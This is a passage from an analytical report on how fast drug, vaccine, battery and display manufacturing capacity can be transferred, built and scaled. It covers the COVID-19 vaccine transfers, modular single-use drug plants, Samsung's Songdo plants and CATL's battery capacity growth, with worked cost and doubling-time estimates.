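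The receiving site then makes full-scale trial batches, called engineering batches, which the company doesn't normally sell. They give operators practice and expose problems such as foaming or clogged filters.

The staff then make validation batches under normal commercial conditions and must stay within limits fixed in advance. Companies usually make three in a row. Three successes are weak statistical evidence, because a process that spoils one batch in five would still pass about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Regulators therefore also want evidence that the company understands the process, and they expect the company to keep monitoring later batches.

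A comparability study tests whether the new site's batches match the old site's in purity, structure and strength. Testers often also warm samples from both sites to see whether they decay in the same way. For stability data, the company stores samples and tests them at intervals. Even for a drug with a two-year shelf life, regulators usually accept a few months of data if the old site's record supports the rest. The company can't shorten those months by adding staff.

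The company then files the change with the regulator, which reviews the data and may inspect the site. The FDA aims to decide on major manufacturing changes to brand-name and biological drugs within four months. The EMA's standard assessment takes 60 days, not counting pauses while the company answers questions.

The durations below are rough figures for moving production of a biological drug into an existing building, and only the review times are based on official targets.

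| Step | Rough duration | Fixed calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Gap and risk analysis | 1 to 3 months | None |
| Transfer of test methods | 3 to 6 months | A little: a standard sterility test takes 14 days |
| Engineering batches | 1 to 4 months | The length of each batch |
| Validation batches | 2 to 4 months | The length of each batch and its tests |
| Comparability study | 1 to 3 months | The time that samples spend in storage |
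| Stability data before filing | 3 to 6 months | All of it |
| Inspection and approval | 2 to 4 months | Most of it, unless the regulator changes its procedure |

These steps would take 13 to 30 months if done one after another. Companies shorten this by overlapping some of them, especially the comparability and stability work. Living cells limit how much companies can speed up a batch. In AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine process, for example, the cells spend almost six days in the production reactor before harvest (Joe, Jiang and colleagues, 2021, *Manufacturing a chimpanzee adenovirus‐vectored SARS‐CoV‐2 vaccine to meet global needs*).

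### An ordinary vaccine transfer

Transferring a new vaccine and setting up a new factory for it typically takes three to four years, according to *Applying lessons from the Ebola vaccine experience*. The drug company MSD took over an Ebola vaccine process a contractor had developed, scaled it up in a plant for trial supplies and then moved it to a commercial site. Clinical results were available in 2017 and 2018, but the vaccine could not be approved until the commercial site was established, because regulators expected MSD to validate the process there.

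Some companies transfer a process in stages. *Influenza Vaccine Technology Transfer* describes agreements under which the receiving company first fills vials with vaccine made elsewhere and takes on the whole process later. CATL's European plants similarly assembled modules before they made cells.

Know-how is another obstacle, because companies spend years adjusting each production step and newcomers can't discover the results for themselves. *Increasing efficiency in vaccine Production* calls know-how probably the most critical barrier to developing second-generation vaccines quickly. It also cites a WHO report in which companies that had received transfers named a lack of staff and research capacity among the main problems.

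### Moderna and Lonza

The American company Moderna had never sold a product when the pandemic began. On 1 May 2020 it announced an agreement with Lonza, an experienced Swiss contract manufacturer. Lonza (2020) expected the transfer to begin in June and the first American batches to follow in July. Lonza could use existing clean rooms at Portsmouth, New Hampshire, without major construction, according to BioProcess International. Small-scale production started there in July, GEN reported.

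Lonza's larger site at Visp, in Switzerland, began production within eight months of the agreement, according to Lonza (2021). The Swiss regulator had approved the first plant there by early January 2021, and it licensed another in March after an inspection, according to Swissmedic (2021).

Fortune (2020) reported a planned capacity of 300 million doses a year from three lines at Visp and 100 million at Portsmouth. The partners had originally hoped for up to a billion, assuming 50 micrograms of mRNA (the vaccine's active ingredient) per dose, but regulators authorised a dose of 100 micrograms. Moderna shipped 807 million doses from all its sites in 2021 (King, *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*, 2024).

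Lonza did not have enough skilled workers for such a rapid increase, and some deliveries to the European Union were late. In April 2021 it agreed to add three more lines in the same building at Visp and expected them to be running in early 2022, eight to eleven months later. Lonza said it had learned from the first lines and could start the new ones faster, but the schedule was no shorter. It was still recruiting in Switzerland and abroad.

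### BioNTech's conversion of Marburg

BioNTech bought a factory in Marburg, Germany, that already made biological drugs. Its previous owner, the Swiss company Novartis, began refitting it for antibodies in 2016 and started commercial production in 2018, according to BioNTech's history of the site. The factory came with suitable equipment and 300 experienced staff, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *BioNTech acquires German manufacturing site to boost COVID-19 vaccine production* (2020).

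BioNTech announced the purchase of its Marburg site in September 2020. BioNTech (2021) reported on 10 February 2021 that the site had started making mRNA. The company validated the process and submitted its data in February and March, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *First look inside BioNTech's Marburg site as it starts production* (2021). On 26 March BioNTech announced that the EMA had approved the site, a little over six weeks after production started and about six months after announcing the purchase.

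One batch was enough for about eight million doses. BioNTech planned to make up to 250 million doses at Marburg in the first half of 2021, or about 31 batches. It put the site's eventual capacity at a billion doses a year, which would take one batch every three days. The process suited a quick conversion because enzymes make the mRNA, so the plant doesn't have to grow living cells.

### AstraZeneca's many sites

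The University of Oxford and AstraZeneca had a harder process to copy. Their vaccine is a harmless virus that carries a gene from the coronavirus, and it has to be grown in human cells. Oxford began transferring the process to contractors while still developing it. It completed a 200-litre trial batch in April 2020, and the first 1,000-litre batch followed that September.

Joe and colleagues assume in their cost model that a plant with one 2,000-litre reactor makes 32 batches a year. Typical yields were at least 1,000 usable doses per litre, so the plant's output would be about

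32 × 2,000 × 1,000 = 64 million doses a year

Supplying the planned 3 billion doses in 2021 would have taken about 47 such reactors running all year. AstraZeneca eventually used more than 16 contractors to make the active ingredient.

The developers changed the process to make it easier to copy. Each batch starts when workers infect cells with a little seed virus. The developers cut the amount needed more than thirtyfold by letting the infection spread, so one 200-litre batch of seed could supply every site. They also removed a filtration step that would have been a bottleneck and required membranes that might run short. The process could run on standard equipment that many plants already had, although more complex processes could produce more virus per litre.

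Yields still varied between sites. In the first quarter of 2021, AstraZeneca fell about 60 percent short of the 100 million doses it was meant to supply to the EU. Its chief executive, Pascal Soriot, blamed low yields at the EU factories, according to Medical Xpress' *AstraZeneca hopes to make up EU vaccine shortfall* (2021). Reaction reported that the problem was in making the vaccine itself, at plants in Belgium and the Netherlands, and that the plants filling the vials were at full capacity. King also names the Belgian plant as a source of low output.

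A British plant had a higher yield. Soriot said that Britain had signed its contract three months before the EU, which gave the company "an extra three months to fix all the glitches" (Research Professional News, *Later EU supply caused by later contract signing and manufacturing issues*). He was defending AstraZeneca against the European Commission at the time, so the explanation suited him, but it is plausible because yields in new battery and display plants also improve a great deal over a few months. AstraZeneca's network released its billionth dose in July 2021 and had made nearly 3 billion by the end of the year.

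### Novavax and Emergent

The American company Novavax had an effective vaccine but struggled to make it consistently. It had sold its only factory in 2019 and had never brought a vaccine to market. Governments wanted local production, so Novavax planned to make the vaccine's main protein in the Czech Republic, Spain, the United States, South Korea, India and Japan. King reports problems with yield, and the protein's purity varied from factory to factory.

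In June 2021, Novavax announced trial results showing 90 percent efficacy. The EMA authorised the vaccine that December and the FDA in July 2022, 13 months after the results. Pfizer and BioNTech waited about a month from trial results to American authorisation. Novavax had transferred its process to several countries, but the first major approvals all relied on the process at one site, the Serum Institute of India, so the other transfers did little to speed them up.

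The contractor Emergent BioSolutions made the active ingredient for both AstraZeneca's and Johnson & Johnson's vaccines at its Bayview plant in Baltimore, where serious quality failures came to light in March 2021. Cross-contamination led to the loss of 75 million Johnson & Johnson doses and stopped production for months. The US government moved AstraZeneca out of the plant, and Johnson & Johnson cut its 2021 production target from a billion doses to between 500 and 600 million. In South Africa, where another company had put Emergent's material into vials, doses had to be destroyed.

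Emergent had a finished building and government backing, but it lacked reliable controls. A plant with better controls would probably have supplied more vaccine in 2021, even if it had opened a few months later.

### Why some transfers were so fast

Using existing buildings probably saved the most time. King says the pandemic left too little time to build conventional new factories, so companies adapted the ones they had. By the rough figures above, starting with an existing building shortens an ordinary transfer from 3–4 years to 1–2.5 years. Other factors must account for the rest of the time saved at Visp and Marburg.

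Much of the speed came from doing steps in parallel. AstraZeneca's partners ordered equipment and began testing materials before the process was final. The first sites made their validation batches while regulators were already considering emergency approval. The developers studied the process in depth only after commercial production had begun. Companies also made vaccine before they knew whether it worked. Governments and charities carried part of the financial risk, which few companies would take alone for an ordinary drug, since most candidates fail.

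Regulators helped by reviewing data as companies submitted it instead of waiting for a complete file. At Marburg, the validation, the filing and the EMA's review together took about six weeks, less than the 60 days the EMA normally allows for its assessment alone. Regulators had more reason to hurry than they would for a drug already available to patients from another factory.

The value of experienced contractors is harder to judge. Lonza made up for Moderna's lack of commercial experience, but Novavax also used established manufacturers, and Emergent was itself a contractor. King concludes that experience and strong quality systems were among the main reasons for success. That fits these cases, but the companies also differed in technology and funding. Novavax was at a further disadvantage because it had no factory of its own where its staff could get the process working before others copied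 it.

The mRNA companies also avoided a common source of trouble by repeating small units instead of building larger ones. Pfizer ran many small mixers side by side to wrap the mRNA in fat particles, because it had no time to develop a bigger mixer. Moderna and its contractors added identical modules of equipment without disturbing the ones already running.

Much of this capacity was useful for only a few years. Moderna (2023) announced that it would wind down production at Visp in the third quarter of that year as demand fell. BioNTech decided to leave Marburg, citing underused plants and excess capacity among other reasons. It could not find a buyer and now expects to close the site in early 2028, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Keine Käufer gefunden*.

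### Attempts to speed up site approval

The United States is trying to offer parts of this faster treatment routinely to new domestic drug plants. In February 2026, following a presidential order of May 2025, the FDA launched a pilot scheme called PreCheck. In the first phase, companies get advice from the FDA while they design and build a plant. According to the FDA, they can also file a dossier on the site, covering matters such as its layout and quality system, before they apply to make a particular drug there. In the second phase, the FDA works with the company to settle manufacturing questions early and speeds up its review of the facility.

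The FDA received more than 80 requests to join the pilot in the first month and chose seven companies in June (FDA, 2026). They include Eli Lilly, which makes GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, and Amneal, which plans a plant for sterile medicines in Brookhaven, New York (Pharmaceutical Online, *Amneal's Planned Sterile Facility Creates Opportunity*, 2026). Another pilot offers priority review to some generic drugs. To qualify, a company generally has to test and make the drug in the United States, using only active ingredients from American suppliers (FDA, 2026).

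FDA Law Blog's *Onshoring Drug Manufacturing* (2025) reports that several speakers at an FDA meeting in September 2025 said the greatest challenge in bringing drug production to the United States was getting predictable regulation, not science. Companies have an obvious reason to tell a regulator this. The vaccine transfers suggest that staff shortages and low yields can delay production at least as much as regulation.

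PreCheck can't shorten stability tests or make cells grow faster. Official review takes perhaps two to four months of an ordinary transfer, so even halving it would save only one or two months. PreCheck could save much more if early advice stops a company from building something that inspectors later reject, because changing a finished clean room can take many months.

It will be hard to tell how much time PreCheck saves, because the FDA considered how far along each plant was and how soon its drugs could reach the market when choosing participants. The seven plants may therefore open sooner than others even if PreCheck makes no difference.

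## Prefabricated and single-use drug plants

The fastest vaccine transfers used existing buildings. A company without a spare building can still save time in two ways. Prefabrication means building clean rooms in a workshop and shipping them to the site. Single-use equipment replaces many of a plant's steel vessels and pipes with sterile plastic, which workers discard after each batch. Suppliers often sell the two together, but each works without the other.

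### What each method saves

Builders of a conventional plant prepare the ground, put up the building and then fit out its clean rooms. With prefabrication, a workshop makes and tests the rooms while another crew prepares the site:

build time = the longer of site preparation and module building + assembly and testing

If site preparation takes 8 months, building the modules takes 10, and assembly and testing take 6, the plant takes 16 months when the first two steps run at the same time, instead of 24 in sequence. Preparing the site faster wouldn't shorten the schedule, because assembly would still have to wait for the modules.

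Single-use equipment reduces cleaning. After each batch, a plant with steel tanks pumps cleaning solutions and rinse water through its tanks and pipes, then sterilises them with steam. The company also has to prove that this leaves no more than a safe trace of the last product, which is called cleaning validation. A single-use bioreactor is a sterile plastic bag inside a rigid holder with a stirrer and temperature control. Workers connect the tubing, grow the cells, drain the bag and throw it away. The plant therefore needs much less fixed piping and steam. It still has to clean the columns that purify the drug, which are usually too expensive to discard after one batch.

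### KUBio

The best-known combination of the two methods is KUBio, a prefabricated plant for making antibodies. General Electric's healthcare business launched it in 2012, and the part that sold it became Cytiva in 2020. Cytiva calls the building KUBio and the equipment inside FlexFactory. Every KUBio plant includes a FlexFactory, so the build times don't show how much time each method saves.

The first customer was JHL Biotech, in Wuhan, China. BioPharm International's *GE Healthcare Delivers Modular Biopharma Facility to China* reported in November 2015 that GE had shipped 62 modules from Germany. The plant opened about six months later. CPHI Online's *JHL Biotech opens innovative biosimilars manufacturing facility in China* gives a construction time of 18 months, while BioPharma-Reporter's *Construction of JHL's GE fitted facility, Wuhan, China* (2016) gives "just over one year". The shorter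 figure may leave out some of the early work.

According to GE, Pfizer chose a KUBio for Hangzhou because it expected to build the plant in 18 months instead of three years, at 25 to 50 percent lower cost. The plant opened in 2018, as planned. Cytiva (2021) reported that Lonza's KUBio in Guangzhou took less than two years from site selection to handover, partly during the pandemic.

These plants were all in China, where Tesla and others have built conventional factories quickly. Pfizer's three-year comparison may therefore exaggerate how much time prefabrication itself saved. Cytiva says in *KUBio The story of JHL* that it can have a plant assembled, qualified and "ready-to-run" in 14 to 18 months. That includes testing the rooms and machines, but the customer still has to validate its own process and get its drug approved.

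### Pods and a portable tablet line

The Texas company G-CON sells smaller prefabricated units called pods. Each pod is a complete clean room with its own air handling, and the customer can place it inside a plain warehouse. Because the air supply is separate, a company can add a pod with little disturbance to the rooms already in use.

In 2015, Pfizer worked with G-CON and the German equipment maker GEA to set up a prototype of a small tablet factory in one of these pods at its research site in Groton, Connecticut. The line is continuous, meaning powder enters at one end while tablets leave at the other. To make more tablets, the company runs the line for longer instead of buying a bigger mixer. If a line turns 10 kilograms of powder an hour into 100-milligram tablets, one hour yields 100,000 tablets for a clinical trial, and 100 hours yield 10 million for sale.

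Engineers can thus develop a process on the same machine that later runs it commercially, which avoids much of the work of scaling up. But tablets are far easier to make and test than antibodies. Pfizer's engineers also had the prototype on their own site, so their experience is weak evidence of how fast such a line could start up elsewhere.

### Eight small reactors or one large tank

Large antibody plants often use steel tanks of 15,000 litres, while the largest common single-use bioreactor holds 2,000. It would take 7.5 of the small reactors to match one tank, so in practice a company needs eight. Cytiva assumes 20 batches per reactor each year and a 70 percent recovery of the drug during purification. If the cells make 4 grams per litre, annual output is

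one steel tank: 15,000 × 4 × 0.70 × 20 = 840 kilograms

eight single-use reactors: 8 × 2,000 × 4 × 0.70 × 20 = 896 kilograms

The comparison below uses the build times Pfizer expected for a conventional plant and a KUBio. The 40 percent saving in capital cost is within the range Pfizer expected. The other figures are assumptions, and they leave out costs that should be similar for both plants, such as nutrients for the cells.

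| | One 15,000-litre steel tank | Eight 2,000-litre single-use reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Build time | 36 months | 18 months |
| Capital cost | $250 million | $150 million |
| Annual capital charge, at 10 percent | $25 million | $15 million |
| Staff, at $100,000 each | 100 people, $10 million | 150 people, $15 million |
| Batches a year | 20 | 160 |
| Cleaning, or bags and filters | $2 million | $8 million |
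| Total of these costs per year | $37 million | $38 million |
| Cost per gram | $44 | $42 |

The small reactors save capital but need more staff and consumables, because workers have to set up, sample and test eight times as many batches. In this example, the two plants' costs are too close to make either the better choice. But the single-use plant can start production 18 months sooner, which is worth a great deal if the company has an approved drug to sell.

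Steel plants produce drugs at a lower cost per gram when a company can fill many tanks. The South Korean contract manufacturer Samsung Biologics budgeted about 1.98 trillion won, or $1.5 billion, for a plant with twelve 15,000-litre tanks. That is $125 million a tank, half the figure in the example. It would reduce the cost to about $29 a gram even with no saving on staff. Matching the plant's volume would take 90 single-use reactors.

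Small plants also benefit from scale, though. In Cytiva's standard layouts, a plant with four 2,000-litre reactors makes eight times as much as one with two 500-litre reactors but needs only 20 percent more floor space.

Uncertain demand favours the small reactors. If the company can sell only a quarter of what the steel tank makes, its cost rises to about $170 a gram, because it still has to pay for the plant and most of the staff. With single-use equipment, it could have started with two reactors and added more later. Contamination is also less disruptive, because a lost batch wastes 5.6 kilograms of product in a small reactor, compared with 42 in the steel tank. If every batch were equally likely to fail, the losses over many years would be similar, but the supply from the small reactors would be steadier.

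Adding reactors of the same size can also save time after construction, because it changes the process much less than switching to larger ones. Cells in a large tank may get less oxygen in some places than in others, so a company that moves from 2,000-litre to 15,000-litre reactors has to adjust the process and show that the drug is still the same.

### BioNTech's containers in Kigali and Melbourne

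BioNTech used prefabrication in harder conditions, in Rwanda, which had no mRNA factory to copy. Its BioNTainer is a clean room for making mRNA vaccines, built from six to eight modules the size of shipping containers, with standard equipment and software. Development began in January 2021, and BioNTech broke ground on the first BioNTainer site, in Kigali, on 23 June 2022.

At that time BioNTech expected the first containers in late 2022 and vaccine production 12 to 18 months later, or by about the middle of 2024, according to DW's *BioNTech builds vaccine factory in Rwanda*. The plant would eventually make 50 million doses a year. The first unit arrived on 13 March 2023, a few months late. Africanews' *BioNTech mobile mRNA vaccine labs reach Rwanda* (2023) reported that it would take at least another year to start making doses.

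The factory was still unfinished three years later. BioNTech said in its *Annual Report on Form 20-F for the year ended December 31, 2025* (2026) that it expected to install two more units in 2026, one to make vaccines for clinical trials and one to fill vials. Together they could supply up to 500,000 doses a year. BioNTech planned to apply for a manufacturing licence in 2027, at least two and a half years after it had hoped to be producing vaccine. By then the first containers will have been in Rwanda for nearly four years, if not longer.

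Besides the containers, BioNTech was putting up six buildings in Kigali. Pharmaceutical Technology's *BioNTech mRNA Facility, Rwanda* lists power and water systems, testing laboratories, warehouses and cold storage. The company also had to build a workforce, which numbered about 40 at the end of 2025.

Weak demand probably also explains much of the delay. Sales of COVID-19 vaccines had fallen, and BioNTech had no approved vaccine for malaria, tuberculosis or mpox to make instead. US regulators had put its malaria trial on hold. In 2024 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, committed up to $145 million to add capacity for clinical trials. BioNTech had little reason to hurry the larger commercial units, though it could still activate them in a pandemic.

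A second BioNTainer plant, in Melbourne, had a clearer purpose from the start. The state of Victoria hired BioNTech to build it for local researchers and small companies. BioNTech announced the project in December 2023, construction began in 2024, and the builders finished the concrete frame in November 2025. The plant opened in October 2026 but won't be ready to make medicines under GMP until mid to late 2027, according to LabOnline's *BioNTech opens mRNA manufacturing facility at La Trobe*.

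The plant will have taken 42 to 48 months from announcement to readiness, including the 8 to 14 months after its opening. That is no faster than the three to four years that a new vaccine factory and transfer usually take. BioNTech used some of the wait to make research-grade mRNA in a rented laboratory from October 2025, and it plans to move those processes and machines into the new plant.

BioNTech may also lose its most useful source of help for both sites, its Marburg plant. It based them on prototypes there, according to its *Sites and subsidiaries*, and its annual report called Marburg a "know-how hub" for manufacturing. Marburg is due to close in early 2028, when Kigali may have only just received its licence. BioNTech can move some of the staff and records, but staff in Kigali could no longer compare their line with a working one in Marburg.

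### Samsung's steel plants

Samsung Biologics has become faster at building large steel plants by repeating them in Songdo, near Seoul. Its third and fifth plants there each have a capacity of 180,000 litres, so their construction times can be compared fairly directly.

| Plant | Capacity | Construction began | Operation began | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 3 | 180,000 litres | November 2015 | October 2018 | 35 months |
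| Plant 4 | 240,000 litres | November 2020 | October 2022 in part, June 2023 in full | 23 months in part, 31 in full |
| Plant 5 | 180,000 litres | April 2023 | April 2025 | 24 months |

Samsung finished building Plant 3 in November 2017 and then spent 11 months testing and validating it. Samsung built Plant 5 and began operating it in the time it had taken just to build Plant 3. Plant 5 opened about five months before its original target of September 2025.

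A new plant can use experienced operators and test plans from neighbouring plants on the same campus, so repetition probably shortened qualification as well as construction. Samsung could also have opened a smaller share of Plant 5 than of Plant 3 at first, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

KUBio build times look less impressive beside Samsung's Plant 5 at Songdo. Plant 5 took 24 months, compared with the 14 to 18 months Cytiva quotes, but it has more than twenty times the volume of the four-reactor KUBio layout. A newcomer could not expect to match Samsung's speed, because it would have no neighbouring plant to draw on.

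Plant 5 is the best example in this section of a new plant that shortened both construction and qualification. Lonza and BioNTech also shortened both during the pandemic, but they used existing buildings, and regulators were reviewing data unusually fast. The KUBio dates stop at handover or opening, so they don't show whether customers got their drugs approved sooner. Even at Songdo, each customer's drug needs its own transfer and approval, and prefabrication would not have shortened the months that samples must spend in storage.

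### Shortages and plastic waste

Single-use plants need a constant supply of bags and filters. In 2020–2022, vaccine makers around the world wanted them at the same time, and waits for some items grew from a few months to a year or more. The US government gave its own vaccine programme priority. In April 2021, Adar Poonawalla, head of the Serum Institute of India, publicly asked President Biden to lift limits on raw material exports.

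Drug makers could not easily switch to another brand, because the plastic might release different chemicals into the drug and the connectors might not fit. Suppliers responded by expanding, and by 2023 many customers had more stock than they needed. A company can also keep a reserve. The eight reactors in the example use 160 reactor bags a year, so a three-month reserve would be 40 bags, plus matching tubing and filters. That protects a single plant against a short interruption, but if the whole industry wanted to double its single-use plants quickly, the bag factories would have to double too.

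Used bags are also hard to recycle, since they combine several plastics and have held biological material. GE, which was trying to sell KUBios, argued that a KUBio does less environmental harm than a traditional plant. This is plausible, because traditional plants use a lot of energy to make steam and hot, purified water. Which type does less harm depends partly on how clean the local electricity is and how far the bags have to travel.

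### Limits on size and idle plants

Single-use reactors are usually limited to 2,000 litres because larger bags are harder to handle and their contents are harder to mix, though a few suppliers offer 5,000 litres or more. Advocates of small reactors argue that higher-yielding cells reduce the need for volume. Doubling the yield from 2 to 4 grams per litre doubles a reactor's output without new equipment. Steel tanks gain just as much, so higher yields help small reactors most with drugs that patients need in modest amounts, while steel is still better suited to drugs sold by the tonne.

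Building quickly can't protect a company from weak demand either. Pfizer agreed to sell its Hangzhou plant to the Chinese contract manufacturer WuXi Biologics in 2021, less than three years after it opened. Lonza announced in 2023 that it would close its Guangzhou plant, also less than three years after taking it over. BioNTech bought a Singapore factory from Novartis in 2022 and hoped to have it running by late 2023, according to Fierce Pharma's *BioNTech telegraphs closure of Singapore vaccine facility amid efforts to 'align capacity'*. It now intends to leave in early 2027. Pharma Manufacturing's *BioNTech to close sites in Germany, Singapore impacting 1,860 jobs* (2026) reported that BioNTech expected this site and three in Germany to become "underutilized or idle" within two years. The Singapore and German plants were not prefabricated, so their closures reflect how much capacity BioNTech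 needs, not a fault in modular construction.

Modular plants should be easier to reuse, because the owner can move the rooms or sell them separately. But a buyer would still need a site, trained staff and a licence. BioNTech's three German plants already had all of these, and the company still could not find buyers. Ostfriesen-Zeitung reported that BioNTech had approached companies working with mRNA, antibodies and cell therapies.

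Adding capacity in stages is better protection than moving it afterwards. Chime Biologics, formerly JHL's Wuhan operation, has opened another plant with eight 2,000-litre single-use reactors, ten years after its first KUBio, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Cytiva-backed Chime Biologics expansion adds GMP commercial manufacturing capacity*. By waiting, Chime avoided paying for those reactors before it had customers for them, but it made little use of prefabrication's speed.

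## The fastest growth seen in battery and display capacity

CATL doubled its total capacity every year, on average, between 2020 and 2023. A single plant probably took a year or more to build, but CATL grew this fast by building several at once.

Growth rates depend on whether one counts capacity, output or sales. In CATL's case the three have often grown at very different speeds.

### CATL's record

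CATL has published most of the figures below. Its capacity for 2020 and 2021 comes from EnergyTrend (2022), its utilisation for 2021 from Rho Motion (2022), and its utilisation for 2025 from CarNewsChina's *CATL reports record-breaking financial results in 2025* (2026). Output for 2021 and 2025 is capacity multiplied by utilisation. The last column shows how long capacity would take to double at that year's growth rate.

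| Period | Capacity, GWh a year | Output, GWh a year | Utilisation | Doubling time of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 69 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 170 | 162 | 95% | 0.8 years |
| 2022 | 390 | 325 | 83.4% | 0.8 years |
| 2023 | 552 | 389 | 70.5% | 2.0 years |
| 2024 | 676 | 516 | 76.3% | 3.4 years |
| 2025 | 772 | 748 | 96.9% | 5.2 years |
| First half of 2026, as an annual rate | 1,050 | 996 | 94.9% | 1.7 years |

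CATL's half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), lists a capacity of 525 GWh. This must be what the lines could make in half a year, because the report also lists an output of 498 GWh in six months at 94.86 percent utilisation. It therefore does not mean that capacity fell from 772 GWh. 中信建投证券's brokerage note *宁德时代 25H1 半年报点评* (2025) states that the equivalent figure for the first half of 2025, 345 GWh, is on a half-year basis. The doubling time in the last row is calculated from these two half-year figures.

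CATL's figures therefore seem to measure how much its lines could make during a period, rather than the annual rate they had reached by the end of it. A plant that opens in October would add only a quarter of its annual capacity to that year's total. This may explain why CATL reported only 170 GWh for 2021, although Gasgoo's *CATL announces 130 bln yuan plus investment for battery capacity expansion* estimated late that year that the lines already in production would reach 240 GWh a year once they ran steadily.

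The choice of starting year makes a large difference to the long-run rate:

2020 to 2023: 3 × ln 2 / ln(552/69.1) = 1.0 year

2022 to 2025: 3 × ln 2 / ln(772/390) = 3.0 years

CATL's sales at first grew faster than its capacity. They rose 185 percent in 2021, to 133 GWh, according to Pandaily's *Revenue From CATL’s Power Battery Systems Up 132% in 2021*, while capacity rose 147 percent. CATL was selling more from each line as well as opening new ones. In 2025 it sold 661 GWh but made about 748 GWh, so sales understated its output by more than a tenth.

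### Why CATL slowed down and sped up again

Weak demand explains much of the slowdown after 2022. By the first half of 2024, CATL's utilisation had fallen to 65.3 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Battery No.1' Chinese CATL Sees 10% Profit Rise Despite H1 Sales Decline*. With about a third of its capacity idle, CATL had little reason to hurry new plants. In July 2024 it postponed the completion of a project in Guangdong province to the end of 2026, and it later moved 4.8 billion yuan from that project to one in Xiamen. CATL attributed the delay to the actual progress of construction and investment, but it would presumably have sped up the work if it had been short of capacity.

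CATL could still raise output quickly, because it had idle lines to restart. From 2023 to 2025, output grew by a factor of 1.92, which splits into

1.92 = 1.40 (more capacity) × 1.37 (higher utilisation)

About half the growth therefore came from lines CATL already had. A forecaster who used output growth to estimate how fast CATL could build plants would have overestimated its building speed for those years.

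CATL's capacity in the first half of 2025 was only 7 percent higher than a year earlier, and at that rate it would take more than ten years to double. By then utilisation was back to about 90 percent. A year later capacity had risen another 52 percent, or 360 GWh on an annual basis, more than ten times the planned first phase at Debrecen. CATL can't have become six times better at copying factories in a year, so the slower rate mostly reflects how many factories it wanted.

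EnergyTrend (2026) reports that in July CATL called its capacity essentially saturated and said it had built up stock in advance. CATL had 764 GWh of capacity under construction, up from 321 GWh at the end of 2025, and expected to open most of it within two years. If all of it opened within two years and CATL added nothing else, its capacity would grow to about 1,814 GWh a year, a doubling time of 2.5 years.

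Plants under construction don't always start production so soon. In mid-2024 CATL had 153 GWh of capacity under construction, nearly half of it in Hungary, but the Hungarian plant didn't begin trial production of cells until September 2026.

### Growth across the world

The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* estimates the world's nameplate capacity for lithium-ion batteries at more than 4,000 GWh a year at the end of 2025, about 30 percent more than a year before. Deployment of lithium-ion batteries of all kinds grew faster on average between 2020 and 2025, increasing more than sixfold.

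SNE Research, a South Korean market research firm cited by CATL, estimates that electric vehicles used 1,187 GWh of batteries in 2025 and that manufacturers shipped another 550 GWh for storing electricity. In the table below, the growth in Chinese output comes from 中国汽车动力电池产业创新联盟's *2025年6月动力电池月度信息* (2025), a battery industry alliance's monthly bulletin, and all the capacity figures come from the IEA.

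| What grew | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| World deployment, all lithium-ion batteries | 2020 to 2025 | More than sixfold | Just over 1.9 years at most |
| World battery use in electric vehicles | 2025 | 31.7% | 2.5 years |
| World shipments of storage batteries | 2025 | 79% | 1.2 years |
| World capacity | 2025 | About 30% | 2.6 years |
| Chinese capacity | 2025 | Just over 25% | About 3 years |
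| EU and US capacity | 2025 | About 50% | 1.7 years |
| Chinese output | First half of 2025 | 60.4% | 1.5 years |

China's output grew about twice as fast as its capacity, so Chinese manufacturers in general, like CATL, were probably putting idle lines back into use. That can't continue for long, because once the lines are full, output can grow only as fast as companies add lines or get more out of existing ones.

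World capacity before 2024 is less certain. World Trade Scanner's *China’s Dominance in Battery Manufacturing*, which uses data from the research firm BloombergNEF, gives China 893 GWh in 2022, or 77 percent of the total. That implies about 1,160 GWh worldwide. McKerracher's *China Already Makes as Many Batteries as the Entire World Wants* gives an estimate of nearly 2,600 GWh for 2023, also from BloombergNEF. Growth from the 2022 estimate to the IEA's figure for 2025 implies a doubling time of 1.7 years, while growth from the 2023 estimate implies 3.2 years.

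The faster figure is doubtful because it implies that world capacity grew by about 1,440 GWh in 2023 alone, when CATL, the largest producer, added 162 GWh. The two estimates probably count plants differently. The deployment series is a better guide to long-run growth because it comes from one source and counts installed batteries.

### Small starting points

High growth rates are easy to reach from a small base, since a country with one factory can double its capacity by building another. Battery capacity outside China, the European Union and the United States almost doubled in 2025, largely because of one plant in Sunderland, England, and investment in Southeast Asia. That capacity is less than a tenth of the world's total.

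The EU's battery capacity grew about twice as fast as China's in 2025, but the regional shares reported by the IEA imply that the EU added roughly 90 GWh and China well over 600 GWh. China therefore needed about seven times as many new machines, buildings and trained crews.

CATL's doubling times of under a year in 2021 and 2022 have the same problem, though less severely, because CATL started from 69 GWh and was already a large manufacturer with several working plants to copy. Even so, it added 360 GWh in the year to mid-2026, more than in 2021 and 2022 combined, at a much lower growth rate.

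### Announced plants and working ones

Forecasts of capacity often add up companies' announcements. In spring 2023, S&P Global expected Europe to have 1,000 GWh of battery production capacity by 2030, three times its capacity at the time. The largest share, 210 GWh, was to come from five Northvolt plants. Northvolt went bankrupt in 2025, when it had barely started up the first of them.

Europe's starting point in that forecast also looks too high. A third of 1,000 GWh is about 330 GWh, but the European Union had roughly 240 to 280 GWh at the end of 2025, after a year of 50 percent growth, according to the IEA's figures. The more likely explanation is that the earlier count included plants that were not yet open or only partly open, though non-EU countries might account for some of the difference.

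Companies do not always build the plants they announce. They can cancel a plant cheaply before construction starts, and announcing early can help them attract subsidies and customers. CATL, however, passed 520 GWh of capacity in 2023. Gasgoo had estimated in 2021 that CATL would need that much before 2025 to meet its sales target.

Even a finished plant may produce little, so nameplate capacity is a poor measure of growth, particularly when newcomers own much of it. The IEA says most battery plants can take more than five years after starting operations to get close to their nominal output. In 2025, companies based in North America owned over 35 percent of US battery capacity, not counting joint ventures with Asian producers, and Tesla had much of that share. Yet these companies made only about 3 percent of the batteries in electric vehicles sold that year.

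### Large display fabs

The largest LCD fabs had a shorter boom. The five Gen 10.5 fabs that opened from December 2017 had a combined design capacity of 510,000 sheets a month, assuming TCL CSOT's second fab opened at the end of 2020 as planned. Each sheet has an area of 9.9 square metres, so at full output the fabs could process

510,000 × 12 × 9.9 ≈ 61 million square metres of glass a year

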